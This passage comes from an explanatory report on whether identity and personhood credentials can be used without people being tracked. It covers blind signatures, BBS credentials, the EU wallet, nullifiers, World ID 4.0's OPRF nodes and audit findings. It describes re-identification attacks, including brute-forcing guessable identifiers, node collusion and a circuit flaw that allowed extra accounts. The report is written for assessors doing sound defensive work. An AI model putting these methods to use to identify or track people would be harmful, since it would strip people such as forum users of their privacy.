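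The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's national privacy regulators, seems to take a stricter view. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft published for consultation in July, a method of re-identification can count as successful even if it works on only one person in a large data set. A data set as a whole is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everybody in it. An average can't establish that, and a low one can still conceal many victims. If an attacker could identify 0.094% of World's 18 million Orb-verified users, that would be about 17,000 people. (This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such a rate for World.)

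The EDPB's draft also gives the example of someone who uses a data set to estimate the salaries of a company's employees and gets one right, but can't tell which one. The EDPB does not count this as a successful attack. The example helps to explain why AI agents matter here, because an agent's confidence can indicate which of its answers are right. Wen and Li found that between 18% and 45% of the names proposed by their six strongest models with web search were correct, compared with between 89% and 97% of the names the models proposed with high confidence. A tester should therefore record the linker's confidence in each answer as well as how many it got right.

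The EDPB warns organisations not to assume that nobody would try to identify people. Motives change, and identification can also happen by accident or because somebody is forced to do it. The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and money that identification takes. An assessor who finds that a credential adds little to the evidence available to a stranger with $4 to spend should therefore repeat the test, assuming the access that a dishonest employee or a police force would have.

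The ICO recommends repeating a test when new methods of attack appear, when somebody publishes data that an intruder could compare with the records, and before giving the records to anyone new. With AI, new methods appear constantly, as the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and the slightly older Opus 5.5 in the study of peer reviewers showed. If newer agents identify more people from the text alone, the credential's share of the risk will change too. It could shrink because the agent no longer needs the country or the issuer, or grow because a better agent can use facts that an older one could not.

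## Checking whether a credential can be shown without being recognised

The issuer's digital signature is unique to Ruth's credential, so a designer can accidentally give her three accounts a shared identifier even after leaving out her name, document number and every other obvious identifier.

An issuer signs a credential with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the issuer signed it and that nobody has altered it since. In ECDSA, the method built into phones and used for many digital identity documents, the signature is 64 bytes long. The signing software normally mixes in a new random number each time, so even two identical documents get different signatures. If Ruth shows the same credential to the forum and the dating app, both receive the same 64 bytes. Their operators can match these as easily as the number 7731, even if the credential hides her name.

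The issuer could avoid this by giving everyone an identical file that says "the bearer is a real person". But somebody would soon post the file online, and then any bot could use it. Each holder therefore needs a secret of her own that she can use without revealing it.

An assessor can start looking for hidden identifiers without understanding the cryptography. They enrol a test user, present the credential to two test services and search for any value that both received, such as a signature, a public key, a serial number or an exact expiry time. A match means services can link a person's accounts. The assessor then searches the issuer's records for any value that a service received. A match there is worse, because the issuer usually knows the person's name. If neither search finds anything, the two presentations may still be linkable, because a secret formula can connect two values that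 look unrelated. Ruling that out requires a mathematical proof of the design and a check that the software follows it.

### Signing a number without seeing it

In 1982, the cryptographer David Chaum proposed the first remedy, the blind signature, for electronic cash. The issuer signs a number without learning what it is.

Chaum's version uses RSA, in which the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All arithmetic is "modulo n", which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The issuer chooses the three numbers so that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e gives back the original number. The signature on m is s = m^d, and anyone can verify it by checking that s^e equals m.

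1. Ruth's phone picks a random number m, which will be her token, and a second random number r, the blinding factor.
2. It sends the issuer m × r^e.
3. The issuer checks that she is entitled to a token and raises what it received to the power d. The result is m^d × r, because raising r^e to the power d gives back r.
4. The phone divides by r, which leaves m^d, a valid signature on m.

The calculation below uses very small numbers: n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, a token of 5 and a blinding factor of 2.

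| Step | Calculation | Remainder after dividing by 33 | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 5 × 2³ = 40 | 7 | Ruth and the issuer |
| Sign | 7⁷ = 823,543 | 28 | Ruth and the issuer |
| Unblind | 28 ÷ 2 = 14 | 14 | Ruth, and later the service |
| Check | 14³ = 2,744 | 5 | The service |

The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the service sees 5 and 14. They can't link the two pairs by comparing records, because other tokens could also have produced the 7. For example, another holder's token of 2, blinded with a factor of 26, would also have become 7. The issuer's records fit both tokens equally well, so even breaking RSA wouldn't reveal which one was Ruth's.

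Real systems use numbers of more than 600 digits. They also hash the token before signing it. Without the hash, anyone could forge a signed token by picking a signature at random and raising it to the power e to get the token.

Ruth can use each token only once, because showing it twice would let services link the two uses. Because the issuer can't see the tokens it signs, it can't write anything into them, such as an expiry date, so it needs a separate key for each kind of statement. A dishonest issuer could exploit this by signing Ruth's tokens with a key it used for nobody else, so that every service that checked one would know it was hers. An assessor should confirm that the issuer publishes its keys where all holders can see that they have the same ones.

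### Privacy Pass

Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attacks, has used tokens of this kind since 2017 under the name Privacy Pass. After a user solved one CAPTCHA, their browser received a batch of blinded tokens and could use one at each later site in place of another puzzle. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard version in 2024. It allows one organisation to check the user and another to sign the token, so that neither learns both who the user is and which site they are visiting. Apple has used the system since 2022 to vouch for its customers' devices.

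A Privacy Pass token shows that somebody passed a check, which is much less than proof of personhood. A service that receives 100 tokens can't tell whether they came from 100 people or from one person who saved them up. The issuer can limit how many tokens each person gets, but it can't stop someone from using them all in one place or selling them.

Two newer designs, both submitted to the IETF as drafts, deal with this. In Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, a holder gets one credential and can show it a set number of times at each site, say ten. Each showing includes a nullifier that depends on the site and a counter from 1 to 10. The ten nullifiers look unrelated, but an eleventh showing has to reuse a counter, so it repeats a nullifier the site has already seen. With Anonymous Credit Tokens, the holder instead spends part of a hidden balance and gets a fresh credential for the rest.

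Checking either kind requires the issuer's secret key, so the issuer and the service are normally the same organisation. This suits a company that wants to limit the use of its own website, but not a government, whose credential has to work at thousands of sites that should never hold the government's keys.

### One signature, a new proof each time

In the early 2000s Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya worked out how a holder could use one signature for years without ever showing it. BBS signatures, named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, who published the idea behind them in 2004, allow the same thing and are shorter. Credentials that work this way are called anonymous credentials.

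In BBS the issuer's private key is a number x. To issue a credential, the issuer combines Ruth's attributes m1, m2 and so on into a single value:

B = g × h1^m1 × h2^m2 × …

Here g, h1, h2 and the rest are fixed public values. The issuer then gives her a random number e and the value A for which A^(x+e) = B. Only someone who knows x can find A.

A, B and e never change, so sending them to a service would make the credential as recognisable as a serial number would. Instead, each time Ruth uses the credential, her phone picks a new random number r and sends two values, A′ = A^r and C = B^r ÷ A′^e. Because of how the issuer chose A, C always equals A′^x, and the service can confirm this with the issuer's public key. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof that it built C in this way, from a B that contains the attributes Ruth has chosen to disclose. A′, C and the proof are therefore different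 each time.

Ruth can disclose "over 18" and keep her name hidden. The issuer has seen only A, B and e, none of which reaches a service. An AI agent with the issuer's records and every service's records would therefore learn nothing from the proofs beyond what Ruth disclosed, and would have to try to identify her from her posts instead.

The service still learns who issued the credential, because it has to know whose public key to use. *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) describes two ways to hide this. For small groups of issuers, the phone also disguises the issuer's key and proves that it is one the service accepts. With 64 issuers, the proof is under 5 kilobytes. If the service accepted issuers from all 27 EU countries, a holder from Malta would reveal about 4.2 bits of identifying information, the same as any other EU resident, instead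 of 13.8. For large groups, such as all European universities, the proof stays the same size however many issuers there are, but everyone has to trust a third party to certify the list.

These methods have been practical for about 25 years, but hardly anyone uses them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025) presents anonymous credentials as a remedy for linking and notes that they are not yet widely used.

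### Salted hashes and single-use batches

The EU chose an older kind of signature for its Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app. The October 2025 version of the wallet's technical blueprint, *European Digital Identity Wallet*, requires wallets to support two formats, one from a standard for mobile driving licences and the other, SD-JWT VC, from web logins. Both formats use salted hashes.

The issuer attaches a random number, the salt, to each of Ruth's attributes and hashes the two together. It then signs the list of hashes. To prove that she is over 18, Ruth discloses that attribute and its salt. The service hashes them, finds the result on the list and checks the signature. Without the salts, a service could work out her date of birth by hashing each of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and looking for a match on the list, much as Pandurangan recovered New York's cab numbers.

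Ruth can show one attribute and hide the rest, but the list of hashes and the signature are the same every time. In *Privacy Friendly Digital Identity Wallets?*, Hoepman (2024) called the design "lame" for this reason. The usual fix is for the issuer to give each holder a batch of credentials that state the same facts with different salts, signatures and keys. The phone uses each one once and then deletes it.

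Batches stop services from linking a holder's accounts, as long as nothing else in the credentials matches. A shared expiry time is a particular risk because it can reveal when the holder enrolled. If an issuer enrols a million people a day, only about twelve enrol in any one second, so an expiry time that reveals the second of enrolment would narrow the holder to those twelve or so. The wallet also has to get new credentials before it uses up the old ones, or it will start reusing them.

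They do nothing against an issuer that works with the services, because the issuer created every signature and knows who received it. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, discusses an over-18 credential in *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)*. If the issuer stores the salts, hashes, keys and signatures, and the services share what they receive, the issuer can find out where each person used the credential. If 50 million people each used 30 credentials a month, a year's signatures would take up about 1.2 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard disk. Anyone with that disk and a service's records could name all of the service's users without any AI.

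Batches are also a lot of work. In the same example, the issuer would have to sign 18 billion credentials a year. *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) adds that wallets must create and manage a separate key for each credential, which is expensive when the keys are stored on special servers instead of phones.

### Proving things about a government's signature

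A phone can also keep an ordinary government credential and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has one. Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google described a fast way to do this in 2024, and in 2025 Google released the software, called Longfellow, for anyone to use. The phone proves four things at once:

- The issuer's signature on the document is valid.
- The document contains the fact that the service asked for, such as "over 18".
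- The document has not expired.
- The phone has just signed a random challenge from the service, using the key named in the document.

The service receives the fact and the proof but not the document, its signature or the phone's key, so it has nothing to match with another service or with the issuer. Governments don't have to change how they sign documents.

The proof is large because ECDSA and the hash function were not designed to be checked inside a proof. The phone has to express every step of checking the signature and hashes as additions and multiplications, then prove that it did them all correctly. Frigo and shelat reported proving times of 60 milliseconds for one ECDSA signature and about 1.2 seconds for a full mobile driving licence on a phone.

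The fourth item on the list exists because digital credentials are easy to copy. If nobody can tell who is showing a credential, its holder can lend it to a thousand people without getting caught. Issuers therefore tie it to a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that holds a private key and never releases it. The chips in current phones can make only ECDSA signatures, and a service would normally check these against the chip's public key, which never changes. The proof has to hide that key too, even if the issuer itself has switched to BBS. Flamini and colleagues give rough estimates of the cost:

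| Issuer's signature | Chip's signature | Time | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBS | A type that suits these proofs | 10 ms | 1 kB |
| BBS | ECDSA | 350 ms | 1.5 or 125 kB, depending on the method |
| ECDSA | ECDSA | 400 ms | 300 kB |

Even the slowest of these proofs takes less than half a second, so speed is no longer a good reason to reject them. Their dependence on chips is a more serious limitation. People whose phones lack a suitable chip can't take part, and a criminal who extracted the key from a single chip could sell proofs that no service could trace to the same phone. Limiting the number of accounts per credential, as a proof-of-personhood system must, would reduce the damage.

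People could avoid looking after keys by using a login provider such as Google or Apple, but the provider would normally see every site they log in to. *OPPID* (Kroschewski, Lehmann and Özbay) describes a system in which the provider computes a different pseudonym for each site without learning which site it is for. Each party's computation takes 2 to 12 milliseconds. The provider and the sites can still trace people if they work together, and the researchers argue that no login system of this kind can prevent that while giving each site a lasting pseudonym. To prevent it, the user has to hold a secret that the provider doesn't have.

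### The dispute over the EU wallet

The law behind the wallet, a 2024 revision of the EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic identity, appears to require more than salted hashes can provide. Under Article 5a, the wallet's technical framework must not let issuers or anyone else obtain data that would allow them to track or link a user's transactions. It must also support techniques that "ensure unlinkability" wherever a service doesn't need to identify the user. According to Flamini and colleagues, the published text mistakenly said "unlikeability" until a correction in April 2025. The regulation also says that users should be able to access services under pseudonyms.

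In June 2024 a group of cryptographers, including Camenisch, Lysyanskaya and Hoepman, published a formal objection to the blueprint. They said the chosen formats could not meet these requirements and recommended BBS anonymous credentials. Batches of credentials can hide a person from services, but Lehmann has said in later talks that ordinary signatures make it impossible to hide that person from the issuer and services working together.

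A month later, *Follow-up to Cryptographers’ Feedback on the EUDI ARF* (2024) showed how to combine anonymous credentials with the hardware phones already have, which answered the obvious objection that phones couldn't run such a system.

The blueprint kept salted hashes and left zero-knowledge proofs for future work. The proofs were still listed as a topic to develop in version 1.7 of the EU Digital Identity Wallet's *Architecture and Reference Framework* (ARF), and the wallet's *ARF Technical Specifications* scheduled a specification for them in 2025. Bormann and Lehmann attribute the delay to two security rules. Wallets that serve as official identity documents may use only cryptography from an approved EU list, which doesn't include these proofs, and they must tie credentials to certified hardware, which supports only ECDSA.

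Those rules make sense for someone opening a bank account, who has to give their name anyway, but much less sense when a person only needs to show that they are over 18 or a real human. In its *Response to ARF Discussion topics*, the AEPD asked the drafters to separate uses that require identification from those that don't. Flamini and colleagues also want to start with age checks, which need strong privacy and less security than a national identity card.

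The legal disagreement is about what it means not to "allow" tracking. If a ban on sharing records is enough, batches could comply as long as everyone obeys the ban. The cryptographers read the law as requiring a system that makes tracking impossible even if people break the rules. Adler and colleagues' definition of a personhood credential is equally strict. The stricter reading is safer for someone worried about hacked databases or a future government.

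The wallet also offers pseudonyms, which the Commission's detailed rules of 2024 base on passkeys, the login keys that phones already create for individual websites. Two sites can't match a person's passkeys, but one person can create several for the same site, so a passkey doesn't show that an account is its owner's only one. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat, 2025) sets out what stronger pseudonyms for the wallet would need and sketches a protocol. *EUDI wallet*, a 2024 article on the German site netzpolitik.org, covered a dispute over letting an outside company supply pseudonyms that would hide a user's name from websites but let the authorities trace it.

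Member states must offer the wallet by December 24, 2026, but in September Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline. By December 2, the Commission had not finished the certification requirements, and a senior Latvian official was saying that practically no country would be on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Version 3.0 of the blueprint is out, and Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0* reports that any further changes should be small.

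Anonymous credentials may come in what Bormann and Lehmann call version 2 of the wallet. Its planners are considering both BBS and Longfellow-type proofs, and ETSI, a European standards body, is working on standards for them. Moro (2026), however, sees little intention to adopt them. Digital rights groups quoted in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

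Anyone judging an early national wallet should assume it uses batches until its operator shows otherwise. They should ask how many credentials a batch contains, what the phone does when the batch runs out, and whether the issuer deletes the signatures and salts after issuing them. Deletion would protect people against a later hack or court order, but outsiders can't easily check whether it has happened.

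### The age-verification app

The Commission published a design for a separate age-verification app in July 2025, so that websites could check ages before the wallets were ready. The app shows a website only that the user is over 18. The design uses single-use credentials, in recommended batches of thirty, and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a later addition.

This is the AEPD's example. The issuer may be a bank or a government office that checked the user's identity, and the website may be one people would be embarrassed to have visited. With batches alone, the issuer's and the website's records could be combined to list visitors by name.

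The best-known flaw so far is in how the app protects stored credentials, not in linking. In April 2026, soon after the Commission had declared the app technically ready, the security consultant Paul Moore reported that someone with access to the phone's files could reset the app's PIN and use the owner's stored credentials. A teenager could use this to borrow a parent's proof of age. In a personhood system, the same weakness would let someone use the one account allowed to another person. An assessor therefore has to check both how well the app protects a stored credential and what a proof reveals.

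### Who can link what

The table shows who could tell that two uses of a credential came from the same person. It assumes that phones use each token or single-use credential only once, that the proof discloses no other facts, and that services don't contact the issuer to check whether a credential is still valid. It leaves out network traces, such as internet addresses and the time between collecting a token and using it. If a service asks for a lasting pseudonym so that it can ban people, the answer in the first column becomes "yes" for every scheme.

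| Scheme | One service | Several services together | Issuer alone | Issuer and services together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same signed document every time | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Login provider with a pseudonym for each service | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OPPID login | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Salted hashes in single-use batches | No | No | No | Yes |
| Blind-signed tokens, including Privacy Pass | No | No | No | No, if everyone gets the same issuer key |
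| Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials | Not until the holder exceeds the limit | No | No | Not until the holder exceeds the limit |
| Camenisch–Lysyanskaya or BBS credential | No | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof over a government signature | No | No | No | No |

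## Checking how the limit of one credential per person is enforced

A service that allows one account per person must recognise a returning credential holder, but the issuer and every other service must not be able to recognise them. The usual method is a nullifier, a value that the holder's phone computes from a secret, the service and the purpose of the proof.

### Ruth at two services

The simplest version comes from Semaphore, an open-source protocol that a team from the Ethereum Foundation developed and World adapted for its older World IDs. In these steps, H is a hash function.

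1. When Ruth enrols, her phone picks a long random number, s, and keeps it secret. It sends the issuer only H(s), her commitment.
2. Once the issuer is satisfied that she has not enrolled before, it adds H(s) to a public list.
3. When Ruth signs up to the forum, her phone computes the nullifier N = H(s, forum, "open an account").
4. The phone sends N to the forum with a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I know a number s such that H(s) is on the list and H(s, forum, 'open an account') equals N".
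5. The forum checks the proof and compares N with the nullifiers it has stored. If N is already there, it refuses the account.

| What Ruth does | What her phone hashes with s | Nullifier |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a forum account | Forum, "open an account" | F204 |
| Tries to open a second one | Forum, "open an account" | F204, so the forum refuses |
| Votes in a forum poll | Forum, "poll 12" | F877 |
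| Joins the dating app | Dating app, "open an account" | D355 |

The forum and the dating app have no value in common. The issuer has H(s) and may know Ruth's name, but it would need s to compute F204 or D355. Even the forum can't connect her vote with her account unless she is logged in when she votes.

The proof stays short even when the list is long. The issuer hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. For a list of 18 million people, the phone needs only 25 other hashes to show that a commitment leads to the root, and the proof hides which commitment it is. The root changes as people enrol, so a proof using last year's root would reveal that its holder enrolled before then. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, which documents the older World ID, explains that the system accepted only recent roots, partly to keep everyone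 in the largest possible anonymity set.

Purposes also let a service allow three accounts per person without linking them. WorldDAO recommends using three purposes, such as "account 1", "account 2" and "account 3", instead of accepting one nullifier three times. The three nullifiers look unrelated, and the person cannot open a fourth account.

### Purposes that are too broad

Ruth's nullifiers for two services differ only if the service name or the purpose differs. If one company owns the forum and the dating app and uses the same name and purpose for both, her nullifier is the same on each and works like the global identifier 7731.

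*Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry that deliberately gives each person a single global nullifier and attaches it to one blockchain wallet. This strictly limits each person to one account, but anyone can follow the wallet's activity and know that it all belongs to the same person. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, avoids this by keeping the global nullifier private and hashing it again with the name of each app. A reader suggested also including the name of each vote in the hash, so that an app could not follow a person from one vote to the next.

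A purpose can also be too narrow. If the forum adds the current month to the purpose, Ruth gets an unrelated pseudonym every month. This protects her, but it also means that a user the forum bans on the 30th can return on the 1st. IPTF, which publishes privacy guidance for institutions on the Ethereum website, calls the choice "delicate" for this reason.

The service usually chooses the purpose, so an assessor should ask for the list of purposes it uses and find out what happens if it doesn't specify one. World's current code fills in a default, so a service that never specifies a purpose would get the same nullifier for everything Ruth does there.

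### Secrets that someone can guess

An attacker can recover the input to a nullifier if it is easy to guess, as with New York's cab numbers and the economics forum's usernames. Suppose a designer replaces the random s with a nine-digit national identity number, so that people who lose their phones don't lose their credentials. A computer that tries a million hashes a second can get through all 10^9 possible numbers in about 17 minutes and match every nullifier in the forum's database to an identity number. Including the forum's name in the hash doesn't help, because the attacker knows it.

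Designers are tempted to use such numbers because a random secret doesn't show that its holder has only one. Ruth could generate a thousand secrets, and only the issuer's check at enrolment stops her from registering more than one. Her passport number and email address already exist, and she can't easily change them.

The remedy is to mix in a key that the attacker doesn't have, but whoever holds the key can still guess identifiers. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF* points out that a single server with the key could try every email address until it found the one behind a nullifier, so its design divides the key between several servers. Vozda and colleagues also divide the key, but acknowledge that this doesn't protect holders from the issuer, which can submit all the identifiers it has certified to the servers and look for the results in the public registry.

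Other values that accompany a nullifier can also identify the holder. *zk-X509* (Bak, 2026) proposes computing nullifiers from the digital certificates that about 20 million South Koreans use for banking and government services. The design hides the holder's name and which authority issued the certificate, but it publishes the certificate's expiry time on a blockchain. As with single-use batches, an expiry time recorded to the second could identify one holder.

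### Secrets that someone can steal

The older World ID used a random secret, which nobody could guess but a thief could copy. Suppose Ruth's former husband gets s from her phone or a backup. He can compute her nullifier for every service and purpose he can name, including those she used years ago. If the forum's database leaks, he can find F204 in it and read her posts. If a service records its nullifiers on a public blockchain, he can look for hers there without a leak.

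WorldDAO says that the older design hides which person made a proof only "so long as the private key does not leak". Ruth also had no good way to recover from a theft. If she replaced s, all her nullifiers would change and she could open a second account everywhere, so a system that let people replace their secrets freely would no longer limit them to one account.

In this design, a person's nullifier never changed for a given app and purpose. *Protocol Internals*, published by World when it was called Worldcoin, describes the nullifier as the permanent user identifier that an app receives when someone signs in with World ID. Apps therefore stored a value that anyone who stole s could compute.

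In April 2026 World released version 4.0 of the protocol, which removes s. The reason, according to a comment in World's code, is that users no longer have to maintain "a single secret that cannot be rotated".

### Computing a value without seeing the input

Version 4.0 relies on an oblivious pseudorandom function, or OPRF. The phone supplies an input, a server applies a secret key, and the phone gets a value it could not have computed without the server. *Pseudorandom* means the value looks random to anyone without the key, although the same input always produces the same value. *Oblivious* means the server learns neither the input nor the result.

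World divides the key among several servers, called nodes, so that none has all of it. The table shows the calculation with two nodes and very small numbers. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The nodes' shares of the key are 2 and 3, which makes the full key 5. Ruth's phone has turned her account number, the forum and the purpose into the number 9, and picks a random blinding factor of 4.

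| Step | Calculation | Remainder after dividing by 23 | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 9⁴ = 6,561 | 6 | Ruth and both nodes |
| Node A replies | 6² = 36 | 13 | Ruth and node A |
| Node B replies | 6³ = 216 | 9 | Ruth and node B |
| Combine | 13 × 9 = 117 | 2 | Ruth |
| Unblind | 2³ = 8 | 8 | Ruth |

Raising to the power 3 undoes the blinding because 4 × 3 = 12, and any number Ruth's phone can start from is unchanged when raised to the 12th power. The result is the same as 9⁵, so it depends on the key and the input but not on the blinding factor. Ruth gets 8 again if she asks with a different factor. The phone then hashes the 8 to get the nullifier.

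The nodes saw only the 6, which, as with a blind signature, could have come from any holder.

Real systems use points on an elliptic curve and keys more than 70 digits long. They split the key among the nodes so that any large enough group of them can answer. The nodes also prove that they used the right key, because otherwise they could use a different one for a favoured holder, who would get a second nullifier and with it a second account.

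### What changed for Ruth in version 4.0

A World ID is now a numbered account in a public registry, and it can have several keys, such as one for each device. The phone hashes the account number, the service and the purpose, signs the hash with one of the keys and blinds it. It then sends the blinded value to the nodes, with a proof that it holds a valid key for some account in the registry. According to World's code, a node also receives the name of the service, the purpose, the time and the service's signature, but not the account number.

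Because the nullifier depends on the account number and not on any key, Ruth can replace a stolen key and keep the same nullifiers. Her former husband can't compute them from the stolen key without the nodes. Until she replaces the key, he could probably use it to start signing up to the forum and see whether it refused him because she already had an account. He would have to do this online, one service at a time, whereas a thief who stole s could check every service offline.

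The nodes also reject a request that lacks the service's signature, so Ruth's employer can't get her phone to produce her nullifier for the forum. In the older design, Ruth had to check on her screen that the request came from the right app.

Nullifiers in World ID 4.0 are single-use, which changes what each service does with them. World's documentation defines a nullifier as a one-time identifier for detecting duplicate actions, and has a separate *session ID* for recognising people who come back. The same account, service and purpose still produce the same nullifier, so the service can detect a second attempt. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* says the change is meant to prevent correlation between sites, but the older nullifiers already differed from site to site.

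According to World's code, the session ID is a hash of the account number and a seed from the holder's first proof. Each later visit includes a fresh random value, but the session ID stays the same, and the phone proves that this session ID belongs to the same World ID. The forum therefore still has a lasting pseudonym for Ruth, and an AI agent that can read the forum gains as much from that pseudonym as it did before version 4.0.

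Session proofs let a service recognise returning users, but they don't show that someone has only one account. The service therefore has to check the nullifier when a person signs up and the session ID when they return.

### What the nodes could do together

TACEO, the Austrian company that built the OPRF service, describes its nullifiers as made from two secrets, the user's key and the nodes' key. World's nullifiers depend on only one secret, the nodes' key. The user's key authorises the request but isn't part of the input, which consists of an account number, a service and a purpose, none of which is hard to guess. Only the nodes' key therefore stops outsiders from computing everybody's nullifiers.

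If enough nodes combined their shares, they could compute nullifiers themselves. World has about 39 million accounts. At 100,000 calculations a second, computing every account's nullifier for one service and purpose would take six and a half minutes. Repeating this for each service would show which accounts on the forum, the dating app and other services belong to the same person. The nodes would not need Ruth's phone or her permission, and an AI agent trying to identify her could then start from all her accounts at once.

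At that point they would have an account number instead of a name. As a further protection, World includes a blinding value in the identifier inside each credential. This value differs for each issuer, presumably so that issuers can't recognise the account. But the same nodes compute the blinding values, so a coalition that included the issuer could probably work back from Ruth's forum account to the record of her enrolment.

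The privacy of version 4.0 therefore depends on fewer than a threshold number of nodes ever colluding, being hacked or obeying the same court order. World records this threshold in a public smart contract, where an assessor can look it up. A higher threshold makes collusion harder, but it also makes the service slower and easier to take offline. In TACEO's example of 13 nodes around the world, if any seven can answer, a request from Austria takes about 315 milliseconds and the service keeps working if it loses six nodes. Requiring nine raises the time to about 515 milliseconds and reduces the number of nodes the service can lose to four.

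The nodes also have to be independent of each other. In its launch announcement, TACEO named nine operators. Seven are companies that run blockchain infrastructure or identity services, and two are universities, the Czech Technical University in Prague and Graz University of Technology. They are separate organisations, but some have ties to the project. Nethermind, one of the companies, audited the older World ID's smart contracts. TACEO's founders came from Graz University of Technology, and its chief scientist is a professor there, according to The Next Web (2026). If all the operators run TACEO's software, a malicious update could compromise every node without any operator knowing. TACEO plans to add hardware checks that a node is running approved software.

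IPTF recommends that services for the general public either let anyone run a node or choose very different operators. It also recommends that these services require operators to deposit money that they lose if they cheat, and publish a log of requests. The log would expose nodes that answered improper requests, but not a coalition that had combined its shares and was calculating in private.

A stolen key would also be hard to replace, because changing it changes every nullifier. Every service would have to let people sign up again, and nothing would link their new accounts to the old ones. The nodes can refresh their shares without changing the key, so that shares stolen before and after a refresh can't be combined. This works only if the operators delete the old shares, and outsiders can't check that they have.

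### What the audits covered

TACEO hired the security firm Least Authority to review the *circuits*, the equations that a zero-knowledge proof has to satisfy. There are two sets, written in different programming languages, and World's code uses the one in Circom. Least Authority's *OPRF Circom Circuits Security Audit Report* (2026) lists six faults, four of medium severity and two of low. TACEO fixed all six, three of which were in a method of generating keys that the live system doesn't use.

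The audit did not cover the verifier, the software that checks the finished proofs. The circuits leave several checks to the verifier to save time, and Least Authority recommended a separate review of it. The auditors also noted that TACEO hadn't yet written the code for moving the key to a new set of nodes. World's documentation now refers to numbered periods for the key shares, which suggests that some form of refresh now exists. An assessor should ask for a more recent audit that covers the verifier and the refresh.

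The other set of circuits, written in Noir, had a much worse fault. Least Authority's *OPRF Noir Circuits Security Audit Report* (2026) rates it critical because it let one person produce several valid nullifiers for the same purpose.

The small numbers above show how this could happen. Suppose the proof only has to show that the unblinded result, raised to the power of the blinding factor, gives the nodes' combined reply. Ruth's result of 8 passes, since 8⁴ leaves a remainder of 2. But 15⁴ also leaves 2, so she could claim that her result was 15 and get a different nullifier. The circuit has to reject 15 because an honest calculation could not produce it, and the Noir circuits didn't check for this. On the elliptic curve that TACEO uses, seven other values would pass for each honest result, so one person could have opened eight accounts.

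TACEO added the missing check. The fault did not threaten anyone's privacy, but it shows that one missing equation can stop a system with a sound design from enforcing its limit. A tester who only signed up twice in the normal way would not have found the fault.

### Pseudonyms in national identity systems

Austria has given its residents a different identifier for each area of government since 2004, and since 2018 private companies have been able to use the system too. Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher (2026), in *bPk#*, describe how it works. A central authority encrypts a person's registration number with a secret key, then hashes the result with the name of the sector:

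pseudonym = Hash(Encrypt(key, registration number), sector)

The key prevents outsiders from trying every registration number. But the authority takes part in every login, so it learns who uses which service, when and how often. It handles more than 2.5 billion requests a year. Someone with only read access to its records could assemble detailed profiles of millions of people. The authority can also link a person's pseudonyms across sectors and identify the holder of one, for example after a false statement or a death.

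An earlier citizen card let people calculate their own pseudonyms but couldn't prove to a service that they were genuine, so a person could have logged in under any number. Krenn and colleagues say that Germany's electronic identity card has a similar weakness.

The bPk# proposal adds a proof that the pseudonym is correct. A person's device computes the pseudonym and the proof in less than 5 milliseconds, and the service checks the proof in less than 10. The central authority no longer takes part in ordinary logins, so it can't record them. It can still link pseudonyms and identify the people behind them, as Austrian law requires.

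The proposal also lets the authority allow chosen services to compute anyone's pseudonym within their own sector, so that a hospital, for example, could keep working if the authority's computers went down. A service with this power could presumably compute the pseudonyms for a list of residents and use them to identify the person behind every pseudonym it holds. Krenn and colleagues say it may be undesirable for private companies to have this power, and their design lets the authority withhold it.

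Neither the current system nor bPk# would qualify as a personhood credential under Adler and colleagues' definition, because an authority can still trace the holder. Either system may be acceptable for a tax office, which has to know who is paying, but would be a poor basis for Ruth's epilepsy forum, because the state could find out who she is.

### If someone breaks the cryptography later

Services and nodes may keep records for decades, so an assessor should also ask what those records would reveal if the cryptography failed, which varies greatly between systems.

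| Saved record | What an attacker who broke the cryptography could learn |
|---|---|
| Blind-signed tokens | Nothing about which holder had which token |
| Blinded requests that OPRF nodes received | Nothing about the input from the request alone |
| Nullifiers from the older World ID | The matching entry on the public list, if the hash function fails |
| Nullifiers from World ID 4.0 | The matching account number, if the nodes' key can be worked out |

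As the RSA example showed, blind signatures hide the holder even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, and so does the 6 that Ruth's phone sent to the nodes. Nullifiers don't give this protection, because the same secret or key has to produce the same value every time, and anyone who recovers that secret or key can repeat the calculation.

The privacy of the older World ID depends on its hash function, H. The public list contains H(s) for everyone who enrolled, so someone who could reverse H would get every holder's secret, s, and could compute all their nullifiers. The privacy of version 4.0 depends on the difficulty of an elliptic-curve problem that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. The nodes publish a value derived from their key so that phones can check their replies. An attacker with such a computer could calculate the key from that value and link everyone's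 nullifiers, as a coalition of nodes could today.

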